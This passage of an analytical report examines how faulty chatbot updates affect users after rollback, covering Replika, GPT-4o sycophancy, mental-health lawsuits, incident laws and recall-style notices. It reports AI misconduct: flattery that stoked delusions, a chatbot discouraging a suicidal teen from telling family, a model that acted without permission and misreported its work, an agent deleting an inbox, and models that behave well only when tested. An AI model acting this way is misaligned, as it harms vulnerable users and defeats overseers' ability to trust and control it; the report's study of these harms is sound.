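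The researchers then compared Reddit posts from before and after the removal. They collected 12,793 posts from January and February 2023 and used software to classify each one's tone and emotion.

| Posts in Replika forums | January 1 to February 2 | February 3 to 28 |
|---|---|---|
| All posts per day | 93 | 374 |
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
| Positive posts per day | 24 | 60 |
| Posts mentioning mental health problems | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |
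| Posts mentioning refunds | 3 (0.10%) | 321 (3.30%) |

The share of negative posts rose from about 25% to 38% and stayed higher for nearly a month, except on one day. De Freitas and colleagues checked for explanations other than the removal. The negative share did not rise in the same weeks of 2022, and it fell slightly after another Replika update in June 2023. Two of the researchers read 100 of the posts that the software had classified as sad. In 60 of them, the writer was sad about changes to their companion, and 40 of those described losing the companion altogether.

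This is better evidence than exists for either GPT-4o episode, because it includes a period before the change and comparisons with other periods. But the removal also drew people to the forums, where posts rose fourfold, so some of the change in tone may reflect who was posting rather than how the average user felt. The data on mental health are also thin, since they include only 63 posts in 26 days and many users never post.

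The study's data stop on February 28, 2023, more than three weeks before Replika restored the old companions, so the study measures how people reacted to the removal but not whether they recovered after the reversal. Researchers could fill this gap fairly easily by classifying posts from the same forums for April and May.

De Freitas and colleagues tested reversal in an experiment with a hypothetical update. They asked 320 users of AI companion apps to imagine that an update had either left their companion unchanged or made it cold and uninterested in deep interactions. Half of each group also read that they could return to the original companion. All participants rated how much they would mourn on a 100-point scale.

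| | Companion unchanged | Companion turned cold | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No option to go back | 8.5 | 50.6 | 42.1 |
| Option to go back | 16.2 | 39.0 | 22.8 |

When users had the option to go back, the effect of the cold update was 22.8 points instead of 42.1, or about 54% as large. The researchers conclude that offering a reversal helps but that avoiding the disruptive change is better. They also found that people whose companion had turned cold valued the app less, apparently because it no longer seemed like the same companion.

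Participants answered immediately, about an event that had not happened, and they read about the option to go back without using it, so the 54% does not estimate what would remain after a real rollback. Mourning might disappear once the old companion was back, or people might remain wary of losing it again. The column for unchanged companions shows that offering people a way back almost doubled their mourning even when nothing had changed, perhaps because the offer made them suspect a hidden difference.

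Replika's users could also switch to other apps. *Technically Love* (2026), a study of Reddit discussions about romance with AI, found that users of Replika and similar apps often described updates as damaging their bond and recommended less restrictive platforms to each other. Lai cites research by Jaime Banks on users of another companion app, Soulmate, after it closed. Some tried to recreate their companion on a different service, while others grieved for it as a death. A company's own records would show only that all of these people had left.

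### Delusions, self-harm and the lawsuits

The most serious reports concern people who became delusional or suicidal while talking to a chatbot. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. The effects lasted hours in some cases and weeks or months in others.

*Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* reports that Anthony Tan, a software developer in Toronto, spent three weeks in a psychiatric ward after conversations with ChatGPT convinced him that he was living in a simulation. VentureBeat recounts a Rolling Stone report about "J.", a legal professional in California who spent six weeks in sleepless philosophical conversations with ChatGPT and wrote a 1,000-page treatise for an imaginary monastic order. He then collapsed physically and mentally, and he now avoids AI entirely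 because he fears a relapse, so at least one effect on him outlasted his use of the model.

These accounts come from the people concerned or from journalists, and they show that someone was ill and was using a chatbot heavily. It is harder to show that the chatbot caused the illness, because a person who is becoming manic may sleep less, talk more and use a chatbot for more hours a day. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found in a joint study that the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This could be because heavy use causes harm, because distress causes heavy use, or both.

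People suing OpenAI make stronger claims about cause. The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in April 2025, sued the company that August. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that he had begun talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March, and that it sometimes suggested a crisis hotline but also discouraged him from telling his family. In *OpenAI faces 7 lawsuits claiming ChatGPT drove people to suicide, delusions*, an Associated Press article, Ortutay (2025) describes seven more cases, filed in November 2025 on behalf of six adults and one teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and psychologically manipulative.

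More allegations followed in 2026:

- A Canadian mother claims that ChatGPT encouraged her 24-year-old daughter's suicidal thoughts and failed to intervene over 18 months, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* (2026).
- Dupré (2026), in *You Are Not Delusional... You Are Prophetic*, reports a claim that ChatGPT stoked the religious delusions of an Alabama woman who took her own life in 2025.
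- Cole (2026), in *'Tell Everyone:' A Man Died by Suicide After Talking to ChatGPT*, describes the case of Austin Gordon, who died at 40 after allegedly becoming emotionally reliant on the chatbot.

In another suit, described in Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*, a man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT worsened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. These are all allegations, and a plaintiff's lawyers select the messages that support their case.

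OpenAI called the seven cases of November 2025 heartbreaking and said it was reviewing the filings. After the Raine family sued, it acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations and said it was making ChatGPT more supportive in a crisis. Altman has written that serious problems can arise "for a very small percentage of users in mentally fragile states". Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this may understate the risk, since studies suggest that 5% to 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking. OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026), an incident database entry with a machine-written summary, presents the lawsuits as the reason OpenAI retired GPT-4o, but the company itself cited low usage.

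Few of these reports include enough detail to tell whether a delusion outlasts a change of model. That would require knowing when the belief began, which version the person was using, and what happened to the belief after the version changed. If a crisis continued from April into June 2025, the belief might have persisted by itself after the update was withdrawn, or the person might have kept talking to the restored version, which also flattered users and could have renewed the belief every day.

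The length of exposure also differs. J. used ChatGPT intensively for six weeks, and the Canadian lawsuit covers 18 months. These cases show what prolonged use may do to some vulnerable people, but they are much weaker evidence of what five days with a single update may do. If a faulty version did contribute to a death, even after brief exposure, restoring the earlier version could protect only other users.

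### Harm from the behavior and distress at its removal

After a rollback, a user may be unhappy because of what the withdrawn version did or because they miss it. The residual effect R(t) includes both, but they call for different responses. Someone who still believes they have made a great scientific discovery needs to learn that the chatbot's praise was unreliable, while someone who misses that chatbot may need support, time or a more gradual transition.

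Timing can help to distinguish the effects of using a model from the effects of its removal. The grandiose emails that Altman received in March 2025 came from people who were still using the model, so its removal cannot have caused what they described. Negative posts about Replika surged only after the company removed a feature. But the removal does not explain all of that distress, because people were already attached, and an attachment may cause no visible trouble for a year and then serious distress when the company changes the model.

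Changing a companion can upset users even when nothing is removed. De Freitas and colleagues asked other users to imagine that their companion had become better at understanding language. Most agreed that this was a technical improvement, yet imagining it raised the average mourning score from 13.9 to 21.4. A trial to isolate the effects of flattery would therefore need a group that switched between two equally sound versions with different personalities. Researchers could then subtract that group's distress, which would come from the switch alone, from the distress of people who had lost the flattering version.

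Probably few users were distressed by the April 2025 rollback, since they had used the update for only a few days and OpenAI's most vocal users disliked it. Many of the people who protested over GPT-4o and Replika had relied on a companion for months. If OpenAI had left the April version in place for a year, the update might have done more lasting harm, and a rollback might have met more opposition.

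Public records also capture grief over a withdrawn chatbot much better than false beliefs that a chatbot encouraged. People who miss a chatbot know what they have lost and whom to blame, so they post, sign petitions and ask for refunds. People who still hold a false belief usually don't think anything is wrong, so they have no reason to complain. They may even remember the faulty version as the one that gave them good advice. The thousands of posts about grief and the handful about inflated self-image therefore don't show that grief is more common.

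## How far a rollback can serve as a safety measure

False beliefs produce few complaints, so a developer who sees complaints stop after a rollback may wrongly conclude that the problem is over. Developers still have good reasons to rely on rollbacks, because they can't find every fault before a release, and keeping the older version lets them respond quickly to faults they find later.

### The case for rolling back

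O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, explain why testing will miss some dangers. People use a general-purpose model in more ways than testers can try. Some faults arise only when the model interacts with other software or with people determined to misuse it, and some harms take time to develop. A deceptive model might recognize a test and behave well until its release. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) adds that later improvements and integrations can create new risks in a model that was safe at first.

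After withdrawing its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, OpenAI similarly wrote that its evaluations "won't catch everything" and that real-world use helps reveal subtle problems, such as changes in tone.

A rollback is also fast because it doesn't require a diagnosis. OpenAI could restore the older GPT-4o without knowing which change had caused the flattery. O'Brien and colleagues compare emergency shutdowns of AI models to those in nuclear power, finance and elevators, where people stop a system first and investigate later. In two early examples they give from AI, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days.

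### What the case assumes

A rollback limits the damage only if the developer notices the fault soon. Extravagant flattery was easy to notice, but the rise in Reddit posts about attachment to ChatGPT went on for months before a monitoring system could have detected it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes monitoring GPT-6 Astra for misaligned behavior whenever outside users have it use tools. This monitoring uses significant computing power and should help to catch a model that takes actions it shouldn't, but it is less likely to catch one that praises users' writing slightly too much.

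The developer also needs a sound version to restore. The GPT-4o version that OpenAI brought back was itself sycophantic. O'Brien and colleagues suggest also withdrawing one or more previous versions when it is unclear whether going back would solve the problem. But the longer a model has been in use, the more people and businesses depend on it. Tay and Galactica were withdrawn before anyone had come to rely on them, and O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will be less willing to withdraw models that many other products use.

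A rollback also works as a safety measure only if the harm stops when the behavior does. In an example from *Deployment corrections*, a user designs a dangerous pathogen with a model's help. Disabling the user's account contains the incident only if the design hasn't already spread. Restoring an older model would have the same limitation.

Finally, for a rollback to be enough, any effects on users must fade without help. Some do, but Bing's users had not fully returned to their earlier behavior three months after a serious bug. A false belief may also last until something corrects it.

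### An estimate in user-weeks

A rough calculation shows how much the last assumption matters. All its inputs are assumed except ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users, because nobody has measured how many people the April 2025 update changed.

If a faulty update leads 1% of 500 million users to change some behavior, such as how often they ask for personal advice, it affects 5 million people. Four days of exposure then produce 5 million × 4/7, or about 3 million, user-weeks of altered behavior, where a user-week is one person behaving differently for one week.

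After the rollback, suppose the number of people still behaving differently halves every two weeks. The total from then on is

W = N × s × h / ln 2

N is the number of users, s is the share whose behavior changed, and h is the half-life in weeks. With these figures, W is about 14 million user-weeks, nearly five times the amount during the exposure. The table shows how W depends on s and h.

| Share of users affected | During four days of exposure | After, if the change ends with the rollback | After, half-life of 1 day | After, half-life of 2 weeks | After, half-life of 6 weeks |
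|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3 million | 0 | 0.1 million | 1.4 million | 4.3 million |
| 1% | 2.9 million | 0 | 1.0 million | 14 million | 43 million |
| 10% | 29 million | 0 | 10 million | 144 million | 433 million |

The six-week half-life corresponds to the 60-day time constant used earlier for product experiments. If the half-life is longer than about 2.8 days, more of the altered behavior occurs after the rollback than before it, whatever the share.

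That threshold assumes that everyone who changed during the exposure was still behaving differently when the old version returned. If 10% changed but nine in ten of them went back to normal immediately, there would be 29 million user-weeks of changed behavior during the exposure and 14 million afterwards. Some of the 500 million users may not have used the updated version in those four days, which would lower every figure.

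User-weeks measure how much behavior changed but not how harmful the change was. Someone who starts asking for blunter feedback counts the same as someone who stops taking medication. The formula also assumes that everyone eventually recovers. If 1% of the 5 million never did, those 50,000 people would add about 2.6 million user-weeks every year.

Even so, the calculation supports rolling back. If the developer left the update in place for a year and the number of people affected stayed at 5 million, there would be 260 million user-weeks of altered behavior. With a rollback after four days and a two-week half-life, the total is about 17 million, a reduction of 93%. If the share affected grows in proportion to the length of exposure, rolling back after two days instead of four would cut the total to about 8 million.

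### What OpenAI promised to change

In May 2025, OpenAI promised to treat faults in behavior, including hallucination, deception and personality problems, as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It was adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also planned to let users opt in to an "alpha" phase for some updates, and to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. In its first post about the rollback, OpenAI had also said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction when using their feedback in training.

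These measures are sensible responses to what went wrong. Sycophancy tests address the most obvious gap, and long-term feedback might have helped because people can tire of a warm chatbot over several weeks. But satisfaction is a poor guide to whether advice was sound. Alpha testers would probably be unusually interested in AI, and because they volunteer, a developer couldn't learn much about lasting effects by comparing them with everyone else.

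Announcing when a model changes would let users reconsider what it told them around that time. But OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and users may stop reading notices that arrive every two or three months.

All of these changes are meant to prevent the next fault or make it easier to recognize. Neither post includes a plan to contact people who had used the April version or to check whether it had affected them.

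### Deployment corrections

In 2023, before any of these events, O'Brien and colleagues proposed a broader set of responses called "deployment corrections", which range from blocking particular users to shutting a model down. In between, a developer can limit how often people use the model, remove features or prohibit high-stakes uses. For example, a developer might switch off a chatbot's memory while investigating a fault, or keep a new version available for programming but not for personal advice.

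They recommend preparing these measures in advance, monitoring the model, acting when a problem appears and following up. The follow-up includes repairing the model, restoring service, notifying customers and reviewing why earlier checks missed the problem. Customers whose products could endanger people, such as developers of mental health apps, should hear first. For individual subscribers, a public announcement, an email and a later update may be enough.

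The framework also provides compensation, mainly for the interruption in service. Subscribers might receive credit for downtime, and businesses might receive money for losses the correction caused. Neither arrangement would compensate a person who had acted on the model's bad advice. This is partly because O'Brien and colleagues were concerned with catastrophes, such as a model helping to make a weapon, where stopping further use is the urgent task. Their framework has no stage for measuring what ordinary users still believe or do.

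A rollback's effectiveness as a safety measure also depends on the developer's control over access to the model. Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone with a copy can keep running it, so restoring an older version on the company's own service does not stop everyone from using the withdrawn one.

### What incident rules require

Recent rules on AI incidents mainly require developers to inform governments. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which amends the state's RAISE Act, define a "critical safety incident" the same way. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the amendment in March 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

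Developers can follow the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI or show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The table compares the two state laws with the code's chapter on safety and security, available at artificialintelligenceact.eu.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
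|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents covered | Harm from a catastrophic risk; death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control; some deception of the developer | The same | Death; serious harm to physical or mental health, property or the environment; serious cybersecurity breaches; major disruption of infrastructure; some violations of rights |
| Deadline for the first report | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
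| Recipient | State Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | EU AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| Notice to affected users under the reporting rules | Not required | Not required | Not required |

Both states also require developers to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

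The state laws would almost certainly not have covered the April 2025 update. They define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have done something specific, such as helping to create a weapon or evading its developer's control. A California Assembly analysis describes the reporting system as a way to track "severe or high-risk events". When flattery leads many people into slightly worse decisions, the harm is spread across many incidents and is not severe in any of them.

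The EU code is more relevant because it covers serious harm to a person's mental health. A developer with reason to suspect that its model had contributed to a user's psychosis would have 15 days to report the incident. The report must identify the affected group, describe the harm and give the dates of the incident.

The code also comes closest to requiring some follow-up. The developer's final report is due within 60 days after an incident is resolved, and resolving it includes taking corrective measures "to rectify the harm, if possible". Regulators could argue that a developer can't rectify lasting effects without finding the people affected. But the code's reporting measures don't explicitly require a developer to contact users or measure their recovery, and "if possible" leaves considerable room for interpretation.

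Users are also unlikely to learn much from the reports. California and New York both exempt incident reports from their public records laws. From 2028, New York's office will publish an annual summary containing only anonymized and aggregated information. Both states also require developers to publish the release date when they deploy a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. These dates could help users work out which version they were using, although it is unclear whether a change in personality would count as a substantial modification.

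### How recalls treat the people affected

In some other industries, manufacturers have to contact the people affected by a fault. An American carmaker that finds a safety defect must notify registered owners, explain the danger, offer a free remedy and report to regulators how many vehicles it has repaired. In a medical device recall, the manufacturer notifies the hospitals and other customers that received the device and, under Food and Drug Administration guidelines, checks that they received the notice and acted on it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that AI developers could look to American rules on recall notices if the law treats a model as a consumer product.

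One weakness of the comparison with car recalls is that a chatbot developer can replace the model for everyone at once, without users having to bring anything in. Carmakers write to owners largely because the owners have the faulty part.

A medical laboratory is a closer comparison. Suppose its analyzer underreports blood sugar levels for five days. Recalibrating the machine corrects future tests, but some patients already have a reassuring result and may be skipping treatment they need. The laboratory has to identify the tests from those days and tell the doctors or patients concerned. Similarly, a rollback improves a chatbot's future answers, but users still remember the old ones and have sometimes made plans based on them.

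According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the European Commission's powers to enforce the rules for general-purpose AI, which include recalling models, begin on August 2, 2026. Removing a model from the market would protect people from further exposure, but it would do little for those who had already used the model unless the order also required notifying them.

### Stopping a faulty model before release

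The surest way to avoid lasting effects on users is not to expose them to the model. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra about a month before it was due to reach the public. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model was intended for ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. It did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its permissions and the other of whether it accurately reported what it had done.

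*OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model would continue a task without asking the user's permission and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe. Such faults can do damage that a rollback can't repair. Pearl mentions an AI agent that deleted a researcher's entire inbox without permission, and restoring an earlier model would not bring the emails back.

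The cancellation is consistent with OpenAI's promise to let behavior block a launch, although the reports don't establish that the promise was the reason. It also left users without an improvement, because the model was less prone to laziness than its predecessor. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and having it persist when a task becomes difficult.

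In this case, OpenAI had tests for the relevant faults and acted on the results. In April 2025 it had no test for sycophancy. Developers can therefore prevent some exposure by cancelling a release, but they still need a plan for the faults they haven't thought to test.

### Limiting exposure and measuring what remains

A staged release exposes fewer people to those faults. If a developer gave a faulty update to 1% of 500 million users for four days, the earlier estimate of 14 million user-weeks after the rollback would fall to about 144,000. With fewer people to complain, the developer might take longer to notice the fault. But even if detection took ten times as long, total exposure would be only a tenth of that from a four-day release to everyone. The drawbacks are that everyone else waits for improvements, and that people in the first stage may have the fault for 40 days instead of four,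 long enough for some to form habits.

Releasing a model in stages doesn't guarantee that a developer learns about its effects on ordinary users. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI first gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organizations and planned to offer it to paying users "in the coming days". The limited release may reveal security problems, but a few days of use by selected organizations is unlikely to show whether individuals come to rely on the model too much. The A/B test in April 2025 was also a small release, and OpenAI took users' approval as a reason to proceed.

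Developers should also record which model version responded in each conversation, because without that record they can't tell whom to notify or study. Storing it would cost little, since it needs only a version name and a date, but keeping it longer than necessary would create a privacy risk. The record would still miss some people. O'Brien and colleagues point out that people who use a model through another company's app are harder to identify, so that company would have to keep its own record and pass on any notice.

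Measuring lasting effects requires a comparison group that never received the update, but this group could be small. Withholding the update from one in 10,000 of ChatGPT's users in April 2025 would have left 50,000 people unexposed. Even if only about a third of them answered a survey, that would be enough to detect the effect of 0.03 standard deviations estimated earlier. These users would get improvements late, and the developer would have to keep the older version running for them. It would also need to give them urgent safety fixes immediately, even if that made the comparison less clean.

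The developer can keep updating the product during the post-period, provided both groups receive each update at the same time. Because Bing's effects lasted at least three months, a single survey in the week after the rollback would not be enough.

The evidence for these measures is strongest for search and advertising. The measures would not remedy any lasting effects, but a developer who used them and found no remaining difference could avoid troubling users unnecessarily.

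### Telling users what was wrong

If effects remain, the developer can tell users about the fault. The experiments on misinformation and AI errors suggest that a warning can help, but nobody appears to have tested one sent after a rollback.

After the April 2025 update, OpenAI might have told users that ChatGPT's opinions of their plans and writing between April 24 and 29 were probably too favorable, and that they should ask again before acting on them. Someone who had stopped taking medication would have needed a more urgent message, advising them to speak to a doctor. To find such people, OpenAI would have had to search conversations for medical advice, which some users would consider an invasion of privacy. A general notice that mentioned medication would have avoided the search but been easier to overlook.

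One objection to notices is that they could alarm people or make them ignore good advice. The case of the Reddit user who quit a project after learning about the flattery shows that this risk is real.

The earlier example of 200 ideas, half right and half wrong, shows when the risk might be worth taking. Acting on a right idea gains $100, and acting on a wrong one loses $150. Assume the sycophantic model endorsed every idea the balanced one endorses, and that the user hasn't acted on any of them before the rollback.

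| What the user does after the rollback | Ideas acted on | Total result |
|---|---|---|
| Hears nothing and acts on every endorsement | 95 right, 90 wrong | −$4,000 |
| Is alarmed and abandons all the ideas | None | $0 |
| Asks the balanced model again and acts on what it endorses | 80 right, 40 wrong | +$2,000 |

Here even an alarming notice is better than none, and one that leads people to ask again is better still. With a milder fault, an alarming notice could leave users worse off. If the faulty model had endorsed only 50 wrong ideas, acting on all its endorsements would have gained $2,000, which a user who abandoned everything would lose. Developers should therefore be more willing to send notices about serious faults than about slight ones, and should tell people how to check an answer instead of only telling them to distrust it.

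Asking again works only if praise saved from the withdrawn version doesn't influence the new answer. The notice could link to a page for reviewing what the account saved during the fault, but this would take time, and many people wouldn't bother. For a single important question, starting a new conversation with memory switched off would be easier.

A developer could test whether notices do more good than harm by sending one to a random sample of exposed users first. A week later, it could ask them and a similar group that hadn't received it how anxious they felt, which old conclusions they had reconsidered and whether they would still accept good advice. If the notice caused needless worry, the developer could rewrite it before sending it to everyone else. Warnings about medication or other immediate dangers should go out without waiting for the test.
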